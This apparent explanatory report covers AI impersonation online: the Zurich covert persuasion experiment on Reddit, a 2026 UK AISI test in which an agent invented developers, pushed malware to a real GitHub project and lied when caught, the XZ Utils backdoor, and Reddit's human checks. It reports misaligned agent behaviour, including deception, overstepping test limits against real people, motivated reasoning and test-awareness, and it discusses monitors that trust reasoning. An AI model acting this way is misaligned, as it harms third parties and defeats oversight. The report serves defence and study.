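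The researchers invented people, which avoided most of the difficulties of copying a real member, so the experiment is no evidence that an AI agent could pass as a particular moderator. The comments were also unlike a moderator's. Jaidka and Ahmed's model identified only two that appealed to the forum's norms or procedures, which a fake moderator would probably do constantly.

The moderators nevertheless regarded the accounts as impersonators. A moderator called DuhChappers told Retraction Watch that false statements such as "I am a sexual assault survivor" broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation of "an individual or an entity" (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). This meaning of impersonation is broader than pretending to be a particular person.

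The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In one, a language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the reply took these guesses into account.

### Who noticed

The researchers told the forum that they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to Ho, in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other members can't see its posts. In their draft, the researchers wrote that members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments.

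Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A spokesperson said that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Both statements can be true, because software can remove an account as fake without anybody finding out who ran it or why. Neither Lee nor the spokesperson explained how Reddit had identified the accounts, so it is unclear whether writing style, behavioural metadata or network signals led to the bans.

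The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers emailed them after it had ended. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, had come across one of the accounts earlier, as an ordinary member. In Community Signal's podcast episode *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment*, he said he had recognised it as a bot and suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but had not reported it. He said this after learning which accounts were fake, which may have made him surer. Still, even if nobody complained, the researchers may have been wrong to conclude that nobody could tell.

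Reddit banned 21 of the 34 accounts, a recall of 62%, but the operator needed only a few to stay active, and 13 did. Together those 13 posted 10 to 15 times a day, or about once each, in a community that the researchers said averaged 7,000 posts a day. The accounts eventually collected more than 10,000 karma. The 62% is also a poor guide to how often Reddit would catch a stolen account with ten years of history, because the researchers had created these accounts for the experiment.

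AI accounts posted 15 of the 7,000 comments a day, so if a detector had caught all 15 but also flagged 1% of the human comments, only about 18% of its flags would have been correct. Whole accounts offered more text to examine. The median comment had 226 words, so a surviving account with 100 comments would have supplied more than 20,000 words.

### The claimed persuasion rates

The researchers never published a peer-reviewed paper. Their draft reports how often a comment earned a delta, with a range of true rates that would be compatible with the data (a 95% confidence interval):

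| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI that used guesses about the post's author | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Using members' histories made no clear difference. The first two rows differ by about one percentage point, and their ranges overlap almost completely. The model trained on the forum's successful comments did worst of the three, so learning to sound like the community did not make it more persuasive.

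The difference between AI and people is larger, but the researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, so leaving these posts out may inflate the AI's rate. The draft doesn't mention the same exclusion for the human comments. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI's comments on the remaining 478 posts earned about 70 deltas. Even if those on the deleted posts had earned none, the AI's rate would be 6.6%, more than double the human rate. The totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a similar 7.7%.

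The AI also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The experiment overlapped with the US presidential election, when many posts were about the candidates, and people may be less likely to change their minds about them. If the human baseline included posts about the candidates, the comparison favoured the AI.

In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) object that the researchers had no controls for bots, trolls or the way the delta system works. Some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots, which could exaggerate or hide the AI's advantage, depending on how readily those bots awarded deltas. Some "human" comments may also have come from a chatbot, which would probably hide some of the advantage.

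A delta also shows only that an author acknowledged a change of view, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted. Outsiders also can't use the archive to test whether the invented identities helped, because it doesn't record which treatment produced each comment.

The setting matters too, because people on r/ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Two in five people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned universal basic income.

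The r/ChangeMyView accounts hid that they were AI but argued openly, so their results resemble those of the single conversation with a chatbot more than those of the covert campaign. An account in a gardening forum would have fewer chances to persuade anyone about politics. The comparison with the chatbot is loose, though, because its users knew they were talking to software and it had no invented life story.

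### The dispute over consent

The researchers acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rule on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that an experiment with consent could not show what malicious operators might achieve, because such operators would not warn anyone and people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them. They also said that one of them had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible on so large a forum.

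The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. This weakens the claim that asking was impractical, because the researchers could have asked and been refused. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on unwitting members. That design is kinder to members, but it can't show whether people in a live discussion would notice an AI account.

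As a compromise, a reader of Retraction Watch suggested asking members whether they would accept some deception for research, without telling them when it would happen. The reader suspected that most would have refused.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice was not binding, and the researchers ignored at least the part about the rules. In their draft, they wrote only that the committee had approved the study. The moderators said that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

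The safeguards were also weaker than the researchers suggested. They falsely told the model that profiled members that those members had consented. They also said that none of their accounts had advocated harmful positions, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder describes an account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, so either the human check missed that argument or the researchers considered it acceptable.

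Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. MacGregor criticised the ethics review on related grounds, saying that the researchers had considered whether single comments might traumatise individuals but had not thought enough about the effect on the community.

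Researchers have continued to run experiments on Reddit without informed consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used accounts to give users awards and studied their reactions. The profiles described what the accounts were for, and the researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post afterwards. This involved much less deception than inventing a rape survivor, but recipients still had no chance to refuse.

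### What changed afterwards

The moderators took about a week to agree on a response. They then filed a complaint asking the university for a public apology, disciplinary action and a promise not to publish, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it called the risks to members "minimal" and said blocking publication would be disproportionate.

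On 26 April 2025, the moderators told members about the experiment. Two days later, Lee called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, without specifying them. By 29 April, the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it intended to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. These concessions came after several days of publicity, when more than a month of private correspondence had failed to secure them.

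The forum's rules already covered the experiment, so the main changes were in enforcement. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it had refined its detection tools. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported in May that the company was also increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, and a policy on such checks followed in 2026.

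Besides investigating the accounts and writing the complaint, the volunteer moderators had to answer members who asked why they were protecting the researchers' names. MacGregor defended that decision and said he had personally removed a death threat from the discussion. Some members sent the moderators abuse, while others thanked them.

The evidence that members lost trust consists of their reactions, and nobody measured trust before the experiment. The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, and MacGregor described the prevailing mood as collective outrage, but people angry enough to comment are not a representative sample of 3.8 million members. A researcher could use the forum's public record to compare how often members accused each other of being bots, or awarded deltas, before and after 26 April. Either figure might also have changed because AI-written comments were becoming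 more common across Reddit.

MacGregor also worried about a loss of trust in researchers, since forums need their help to deal with AI accounts. When he gave the interview, the moderators were still unsure whether they could notify everyone who had talked to the fake accounts.

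## An AI agent's fake developers in the 2026 UK security test

In July 2026, an AI agent invented software developers who asked the owner of a real software project to accept a piece of code. The owner could examine that code, whereas members of r/ChangeMyView could judge only the accounts and their arguments, because those accounts never asked them for anything.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, was taking a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what AI models can do. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

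### The test and its settings

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent.

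The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not told the agents what they must not do online. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, called the attacks unsurprising under these settings.

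Some of the instructions also wrongly put the part of the network needed for the solution off-limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute thinks a nearly impossible task pushes a model towards breaking rules, but some agents overstepped even when their instructions were correct.

### The attempt on myNetwork

In the most serious case, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network fetched software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and searched there for related projects. Reuters (2026) identified the project it chose as myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted a change containing hidden malware from an account called miraholt31.

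Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the change while looking for projects to help with to improve his CV. When he posted a warning on the project's page, miraholt31 replied that the change was harmless. A second account, in the name of Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, agreed with miraholt31 and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

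The agent kept going after it was exposed. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how it rewrote the code's history, called the malware an accident and timed further endorsements to look independent. It also emailed developers under false names. According to XenoSpectrum, it pretended to fix the problem while trying to add the malicious code again, and continued until it used up the run's text allowance.

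Agents in separate runs also found one another on GitHub. One left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed. As on Moltbook, a search for a change of operator would probably have missed these handovers.

### Invented people or copied ones

Press accounts leave some doubt about whether the agent impersonated a real person. Reuters writes that it was "masquerading as" Lena Brandt, which could mean that a real engineer has that name, but also calls the accounts fake personas. The Record calls the identities fabricated. In its own report, the institute says that the agent researched the project's real maintainers and created "multiple fake identities", but does not describe any of them as a copy of a real person.

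The agent most likely invented all of the developers. If so, the case involves invented people posing as a group of independent voices, and it does not test whether an agent can pass as a known member. The closest example was an attempt in another run to log in to a real developer's GitHub account, which XenoSpectrum lists among the actions Anthropic found. Nobody has confirmed that any of these attempts succeeded.

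An impersonator on GitHub can submit code under a real, trusted developer's name. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025) describes a study of 12.5 million submissions, which found this hard to detect because GitHub records it in the same way as ordinary collaboration. Developers can sign their code with a cryptographic key, but few do, partly because it is inconvenient. A signature would not have exposed miraholt31, because an invented developer can have a key too.

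### What stopped it

Demir and the maintainer kept the malware out of myNetwork by examining the code. According to the institute, a member of the public suspected the change and opened it in an isolated environment built for suspicious code.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and the institute ended every run within an hour. The agents had been overstepping since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

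Neither discovery involved a stylometric tool or bot detector, and the detectors described so far would have had little evidence to use. An invented developer has no earlier writing for a style verifier to compare. The two accounts are known to have appeared together in only one discussion, and the rule that Kumar and colleagues used requires more. A detector of machine-written text might have flagged the comments, but it might also have flagged those of honest developers who write with AI.

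Demir also mistook the AI agent for a human because, he told Reuters, it was lying to him. The mistake did not matter to the project because he judged the code correctly.

The commentary *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code* argues that checks for shared IP addresses and similar wording will miss AI-generated accounts that are distinct and consistent. It recommends watching for several new accounts supporting the same contested request. That sign was visible to anyone here, but a moderator could not have used it to decide whom to believe. Demir, who found the malware, was also new to the project and would have been ignored under a rule against trusting people without a record there.

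### A real developer mistaken for an invented one

Mythos 5 also mistook the real people it was targeting for part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it called them "personas", although it had concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, followed this up for the institute. They asked Mythos 5 and other models directly whether the maintainer was a real person, and collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the answers. Every one supported the conclusion that he was simulated. Several relied on signs that a forum might use to spot a fake member:

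| What the model pointed to | Why it proves little |
|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | Many human developers use such assistants |
| The maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools and invited contributions | Both are common among real developers |
| He proposed changes and approved them himself within about a minute | People who work with AI tools do this too |
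| The project's theme suited the exercise | The model had found the project by searching for that theme |

Each of these signs has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so even a long list of them should barely change anyone's mind. The last row can also mislead moderators. If a moderator finds an account by searching the forum for accounts that resemble a suspect, the resemblance is not extra evidence.

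Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real person did not reliably stop its attacks. A long-running agent periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to say, in up to 16 different ways, that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it separately whether an attack would harm a real person, it usually said yes once the summary contained about four of the edits.

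The researchers think this is probably motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They had no access to details of the model's training, so their explanation is a hypothesis. An operator, unlike a forum, can read an agent's reasoning, but a monitor that trusts the reasoning may accept the excuse. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason.

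### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day as the institute's investigation. It called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports.

To test whether the behaviour was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on each several times. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the model started out stuck. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the most common explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

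| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
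| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models that followed Mythos 5 attacked far less, while the attack rate rose with each new OpenAI model. GPT-5.5's attack rate was zero, which is not reassuring because the model mostly stopped when it could see no workable way to attack. The test may understate Opus 4.8's rate, since three quarters of its runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text. Even so, it created a fake identity in 27% of them.

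According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the fall in the Claude models. The institute's researchers say they cannot separate the effect of training from that of the models' growing suspicion that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse on a real forum. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have against people it believed to be real.

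The results also cannot rule out rare attacks. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, and a model that attacked in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 without an attack. The runs repeated the same 100 scenarios three times, so the uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies.

The institute has since stopped routinely allowing internet access in these tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is to review the incident.

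### XZ Utils

The agent spent at most four days on its invented developers, while somebody spent more than two years on an invented developer in the earlier XZ Utils case. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone for years. In 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him small, useful fixes.

In the spring and summer of 2022, accounts called Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's public mailing list that changes were taking too long, and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan was already helping and might take a larger role. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add code without Collin's approval.

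In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed in late March that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most of the Linux versions people use for everyday work.

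Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people ran the accounts that pressured Collin. The campaign began before ChatGPT existed, so people almost certainly wrote its early messages. AI agents may shorten the preparation. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent-run account, Kai Gritun, that submitted technically correct fixes to popular projects and quickly built a reputation that would take a human developer months. TechNadu compares this with XZ Utils, but the similar way of earning trust is not evidence that the account had a similar purpose.

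### Visible beforehand, or only in hindsight

The two cases gave their communities different chances to notice:

| Sign | myNetwork, July 2026 | XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with little history take the same side | Visible at the time | Visible at the time |
| They press an overworked volunteer to decide | Visible at the time | Visible at the time |
| The code is malicious | Visible to anyone who examined the change | Well hidden, and found only after release |
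| One operator runs the accounts | Known only from the institute's records | Suspected afterwards, never proved |
| Time zones in the record conflict | Not reported | Public, but nobody looked until afterwards |

The pressure on Collin looks damning now, but impatient users are common on volunteer projects, and most of them only want a working program. Most of Jia Tan's changes carried a time zone used in East Asia and a few carried one used in Eastern Europe, but an honest developer who travelled might also leave that pattern.

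Jia Tan had also done real, good work. The useful fixes were evidence that Jia Tan could program, but Collin had no practical way to learn whether the name belonged to a real person.

### Checking the request

The attempt on myNetwork failed because the maintainer only needed to know what the code did, not who miraholt31 was. This kind of check works equally well against a person, an AI agent, a stolen account or a group of sockpuppets, without accusing anyone of being fake. It also protects honest newcomers, since anyone can submit a good change.

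Similarly, forum members and moderators can examine the request or claim an account makes before examining the account itself. If a moderator's account announces free tokens, members can check whether the project has announced them anywhere else. If three members vouch for a download, a moderator can test the file on an isolated machine, even if they all sound sincere. The number of supporters should count for little, because an agent can easily create more.

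But checking takes time and skill. The institute warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped its agents from succeeding. Demir, who found the malware, had not been assigned to look for it, and replies from two fake accounts nearly persuaded him he was wrong.

The method also failed at XZ Utils. Once Jia Tan was a maintainer, nobody had to approve Jia Tan's changes. The decisive request was to give Jia Tan more power over the project, and it contained nothing that Collin could open and test. Granting that power meant trusting the person, so identity still mattered. Projects and forums can limit the damage by requiring a second trusted person to approve releases, mass bans or announcements, though this would have been hard for Collin, who had almost nobody else to ask.

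## Reddit's human checks, bot labels and moderator marks

Forums can seldom test an opinion or a life story, so many platforms look at the account instead. On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out the site's approach in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The policy tries to establish whether a person or a program is behind an account. This only partly overlaps with detecting impersonation, since a person can impersonate a moderator using a stolen password, and many programs are honest helper bots.

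### The policy of March 2026

Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an [App] label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions, one for programs built on Reddit's own developer platform and one for other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their developers have registered. From 31 March, Reddit moved the label from the content that apps posted to the account's profile. It also encouraged people who run programs to keep a separate personal account.

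An account that looks automated, for instance because it posts very fast, may have to confirm that a person is behind it. If it fails, Reddit may restrict it. Huffman wrote that these checks would be rare and that Reddit was not introducing them for everyone. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit wants to know that an account has a human operator without learning the operator's identity. He discussed three kinds of check:

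- Passkeys let someone log in by unlocking a phone or computer, usually with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Huffman called them a great starting point but conceded that they show only that "a human probably did something".
- Biometric services run by other companies, such as World ID, can show that somebody is a distinct individual without giving Reddit a name. World ID is best known for the Orb, a device that scans people's eyes.
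- Government ID services come last. Some countries, including the UK and Australia, require Reddit to use them, and Huffman described them as "the least secure, least private, and least preferred".

Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition, for its human checks and was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

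Huffman also said that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before anybody sees them. Some readers took this for a new campaign, and PPC Land corrected its article *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) to explain that the removals were a long-standing operation. The figure is only a count of removals, so it doesn't measure the precision or recall of Reddit's detection. Most accounts removed before anyone sees them can't have had time to earn a reputation, so the figure is weak evidence about impostors who have one.

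Reddit did not ban AI-written posts sitewide. Huffman called AI writing annoying but expected it to be part of how people communicate, and he let communities set their own rules. This decision makes sense because detectors do poorly on text that a person wrote and a model polished, so a sitewide ban would have penalized many honest members. However, under this policy an operator can have a model write everything and still satisfy Reddit that a human is behind the account.

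In the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, the researchers said that one of them read every comment before it was posted, so a person could have passed a human check for each account. It is less clear whether the accounts would have needed a label. According to PPC Land, Huffman indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control. Confirming that a person was involved would not have shown that the accounts' claims about abuse and ethnicity were false.

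### Changes between July and December

In July, Reddit published figures for its own AI systems for fighting spam. 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) reports that the systems block 23 million views of spam a day, intercept about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel nearly two million votes that Reddit considers inauthentic. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%.

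The 20% refers to January to March 2026, so the policy of 25 March can explain very little of it. The number of blocked views must be an estimate, because views that never happened can't be counted. The cancelled votes are more relevant to sockpuppets, since mutual voting was one of the clearest signs of them in the Disqus data. Reddit can see who voted for what, but its members can't. The July figures don't cover human checks, so they don't show how many accounts Reddit has challenged or how many of those belonged to real people.

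Much of the July publicity was about companies that plant favourable comments, hoping chatbots will repeat them. A marketer with a phone can pass a human check as easily as anyone else. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that Reddit still relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules.

Reddit also began to restrict access to the site. It limited Old Reddit, a stripped-down version popular with long-time users, to people logged in to accounts more than six months old. In August, Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty of Reddit's war on AI* that the company planned to retire its public API, which outside programs use to read the site. In late October, Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay (2026) reported in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In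 Soon* that the company planned to test this outside the United States first, and that Huffman said most unauthorised copying of Reddit's data happened through logged-out browsing.

The six-month rule keeps out programs that create new accounts in bulk, but a stolen or bought account easily passes it, and the rule may even make old accounts more valuable to sellers. Retiring the API could deprive outside researchers of the records they use to compare accounts. Moderators complained in 2025 that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting history, PPC Land reports. Reddit's software can still read hidden histories, but a member would need an account's full history to notice that it claims to be a trauma counsellor in one thread and a patient with no medical training in another.

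### What a label tells a reader

Social Media Today quotes Huffman's explanation of the label: "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". An account without the label doesn't necessarily belong to a person.

A missing bot label does almost nothing to rule out a deliberate impostor, who has no reason to register. If 80% of automated accounts carried the label and no human account did, the odds that an unlabeled account is automated would be a fifth of what they were before checking for the label. But the unlabeled 20% would include nearly all the accounts meant to deceive.

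Reddit can also label the wrong account. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who uses a small program for repetitive tasks but writes every comment in an ordinary browser. If Reddit detected the program, members might see an [App] label on a real person who was trying to warn them about a scam. Moderators can avoid this by running the program from a second account, as Reddit recommends. However, members who are used to moderators having helper accounts may be less suspicious of a lookalike account that claims to be one.

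### A person is present, but which person?

A passkey works in four steps:

1. When a member sets one up, the phone or computer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends the device a random number.
3. The device asks for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, then uses the private key to sign the number.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature.

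The member's face and fingerprint never leave the device. A fake login page cannot collect anything useful, because the device uses the key only for the site it belongs to.

A passkey check shows that somebody has just unlocked a device, but not whether that person ran the account last year or wrote its posts. An AI agent may carry on posting after the person leaves. A thief who takes over an account that has no passkey could create one on their own phone and pass the check.

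The same technology is much more useful for protecting logins. If a moderator's account already has a passkey and accepts no other login method, a thief needs the moderator's device or access to the service that stores the passkey. A stolen password won't work, and neither will the trick Malwarebytes described, in which a stranger persuades someone to share a login code. The protection fails if the thief persuades the owner to change the account's email address and the site allows a reset through the new one.

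It also fails if the thief steals a session instead of a login. A browser stays logged in by holding a token that the site accepts in place of the password, and anyone who copies the token gets in. Rocket Pool's team blamed a stolen session for its intrusion. A passkey check at login might not have stopped that intruder, but a second check before a mass ban or a server-wide announcement could have.

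The table applies these checks to the four kinds of impersonation. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, since Reddit has published no results for them.

| Situation | A person must be present | Each person must be distinct | Passkey required to log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken-over account | The thief passes | Helps only if the owner enrolled earlier | Stops most password thefts, but not stolen sessions or sales |
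| Lookalike account | The impostor passes | Limits how many one person can run | No effect |
| Invented person | The operator passes | Limits how many one person can run | No effect |
| Group posing as independent voices | One operator can pass for every account | Can expose the shared operator | No effect |

Passing a check should therefore reassure a moderator only about some threats. Suppose the odds are 1 to 4 that a suspicious account is an impostor, and 95% of honest members would pass. If any impostor would be an unattended program that passes 5% of the time, a pass lowers the odds to about 1 to 76. If the impostor has a person available to take the check and passes 90% of the time, the odds fall only to about 1 to 4.2.

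Checking whether accounts belong to different people could do more against groups of accounts. A verification service can give a site a code for each person that stays the same on that site and is meaningless elsewhere. Reddit could then see that five accounts in an argument share a code without learning whose it is. But many people keep a second account for health questions or an unpopular hobby, and a record of shared codes would link those accounts too. Reddit could reduce this privacy risk by comparing codes only among accounts that vote or comment in the same discussion. Even then, an operator could pay other people to enrol so that each account had a different code.

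### How forums mark their moderators

These checks don't show whether an account speaks for the community, so forums use separate marks for that. Reddit moderators can mark a comment as official, which adds "MOD" beside their name, but they usually don't do this when they are just chatting. They can also message a member from a shared mailbox, under the community's name. Discord servers give moderators a role, often with a coloured name, and Telegram groups show a title such as "admin" beside an administrator's messages.

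Each of these marks works only where it was issued. In a private message, a member sees a name and a picture, which anybody can copy, and on another site or in an email there may be nothing to check. A missing mark proves little, since real moderators also write to people privately. A cautious member can check the exact username against the community's list of moderators, or write to the moderators' shared mailbox and ask.

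Reddit's grey checkmarks have a similar limit. The company began testing them in December 2025 to show who is behind accounts run by brands, publishers and creators, not volunteer moderators. In any case, a mark shows only the account's status, not who is using it. At Ledger and Rocket Pool, someone other than the moderator was using a real account with a real moderator role.

The hijackers used those accounts to make public announcements. In the false-report scam, the stranger has no badge, so the conversation happens in private, where the victim cannot see how other members react.

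The evidence on these frauds so far is about people, and no published account identifies an AI agent as the impostor. The closest confirmed case is the German wiki where OpenAI's agents posed as moderators, but those agents were not asking members for money. An agent could plausibly run a private scam, which would require keeping up many patient conversations at once.

Many cryptocurrency groups tell members that their administrators will never message them first. The rule is crude, but members can apply it without judging writing style, and it works equally well against a person or an AI agent. It depends on members remembering it and real moderators obeying it. It does not protect against a hijacked account that posts a public announcement.

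### The work that volunteers do

Platforms leave most judgements about individual posts to moderators. In 2023, Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Without reliable tools, the moderators relied on clues that were slow to check and often wrong. They had limited some of the disruption by working out with their members what use of AI was acceptable. The interviews took place in ChatGPT's first year, when models were weaker.

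Sarah Gilbert, one of the critics of the Zurich experiment, helps moderate r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), she writes that the moderators used to spend their time judging expertise and now also have to judge whether the writer is human. They have to remove machine-written answers quickly to leave room for better ones, because a model produces a plausible answer almost at once, an expert takes a long time to write a good one, and early answers have longer to collect votes.

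Gilbert cites estimates that AI produces about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and says volunteer moderators are one reason for the difference. Moderation plausibly contributes, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the sites. For example, people post on LinkedIn to advance their careers, which may make them more willing to use a chatbot. These estimates also depend on AI detectors, whose errors matter most where the true share is small.

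Members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. The community does have AI-powered bots, but Gilbert says they are rarely the ones accused. The accused are often real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. People who learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are also frequently accused. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have also mistakenly banned real people as bots. Although there is an appeals system, Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after a false accusation.

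Huffman said that Reddit would make it easier to report suspected bots and also use informal signals, such as comments that call an account a bot. If accusations on r/AskHistorians are typical, such comments fall mostly on people who write formally or unusually, and using them as signals would lead Reddit's software to challenge those people. Several accusations under one post are also not independent evidence, because members read each other's comments before joining in. PPC Land reports a related worry that hostile users could report people with minority views to trigger checks on them. Huffman's post did not describe specific safeguards against this.

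Reports from members are still valuable. Demir's warning about the malware in myNetwork, for example, pointed to something in the code that others could examine. Reddit could give more weight to a report that an account has asked for a login code than to a comment that somebody "sounds like ChatGPT", because the first gives it much more to investigate.

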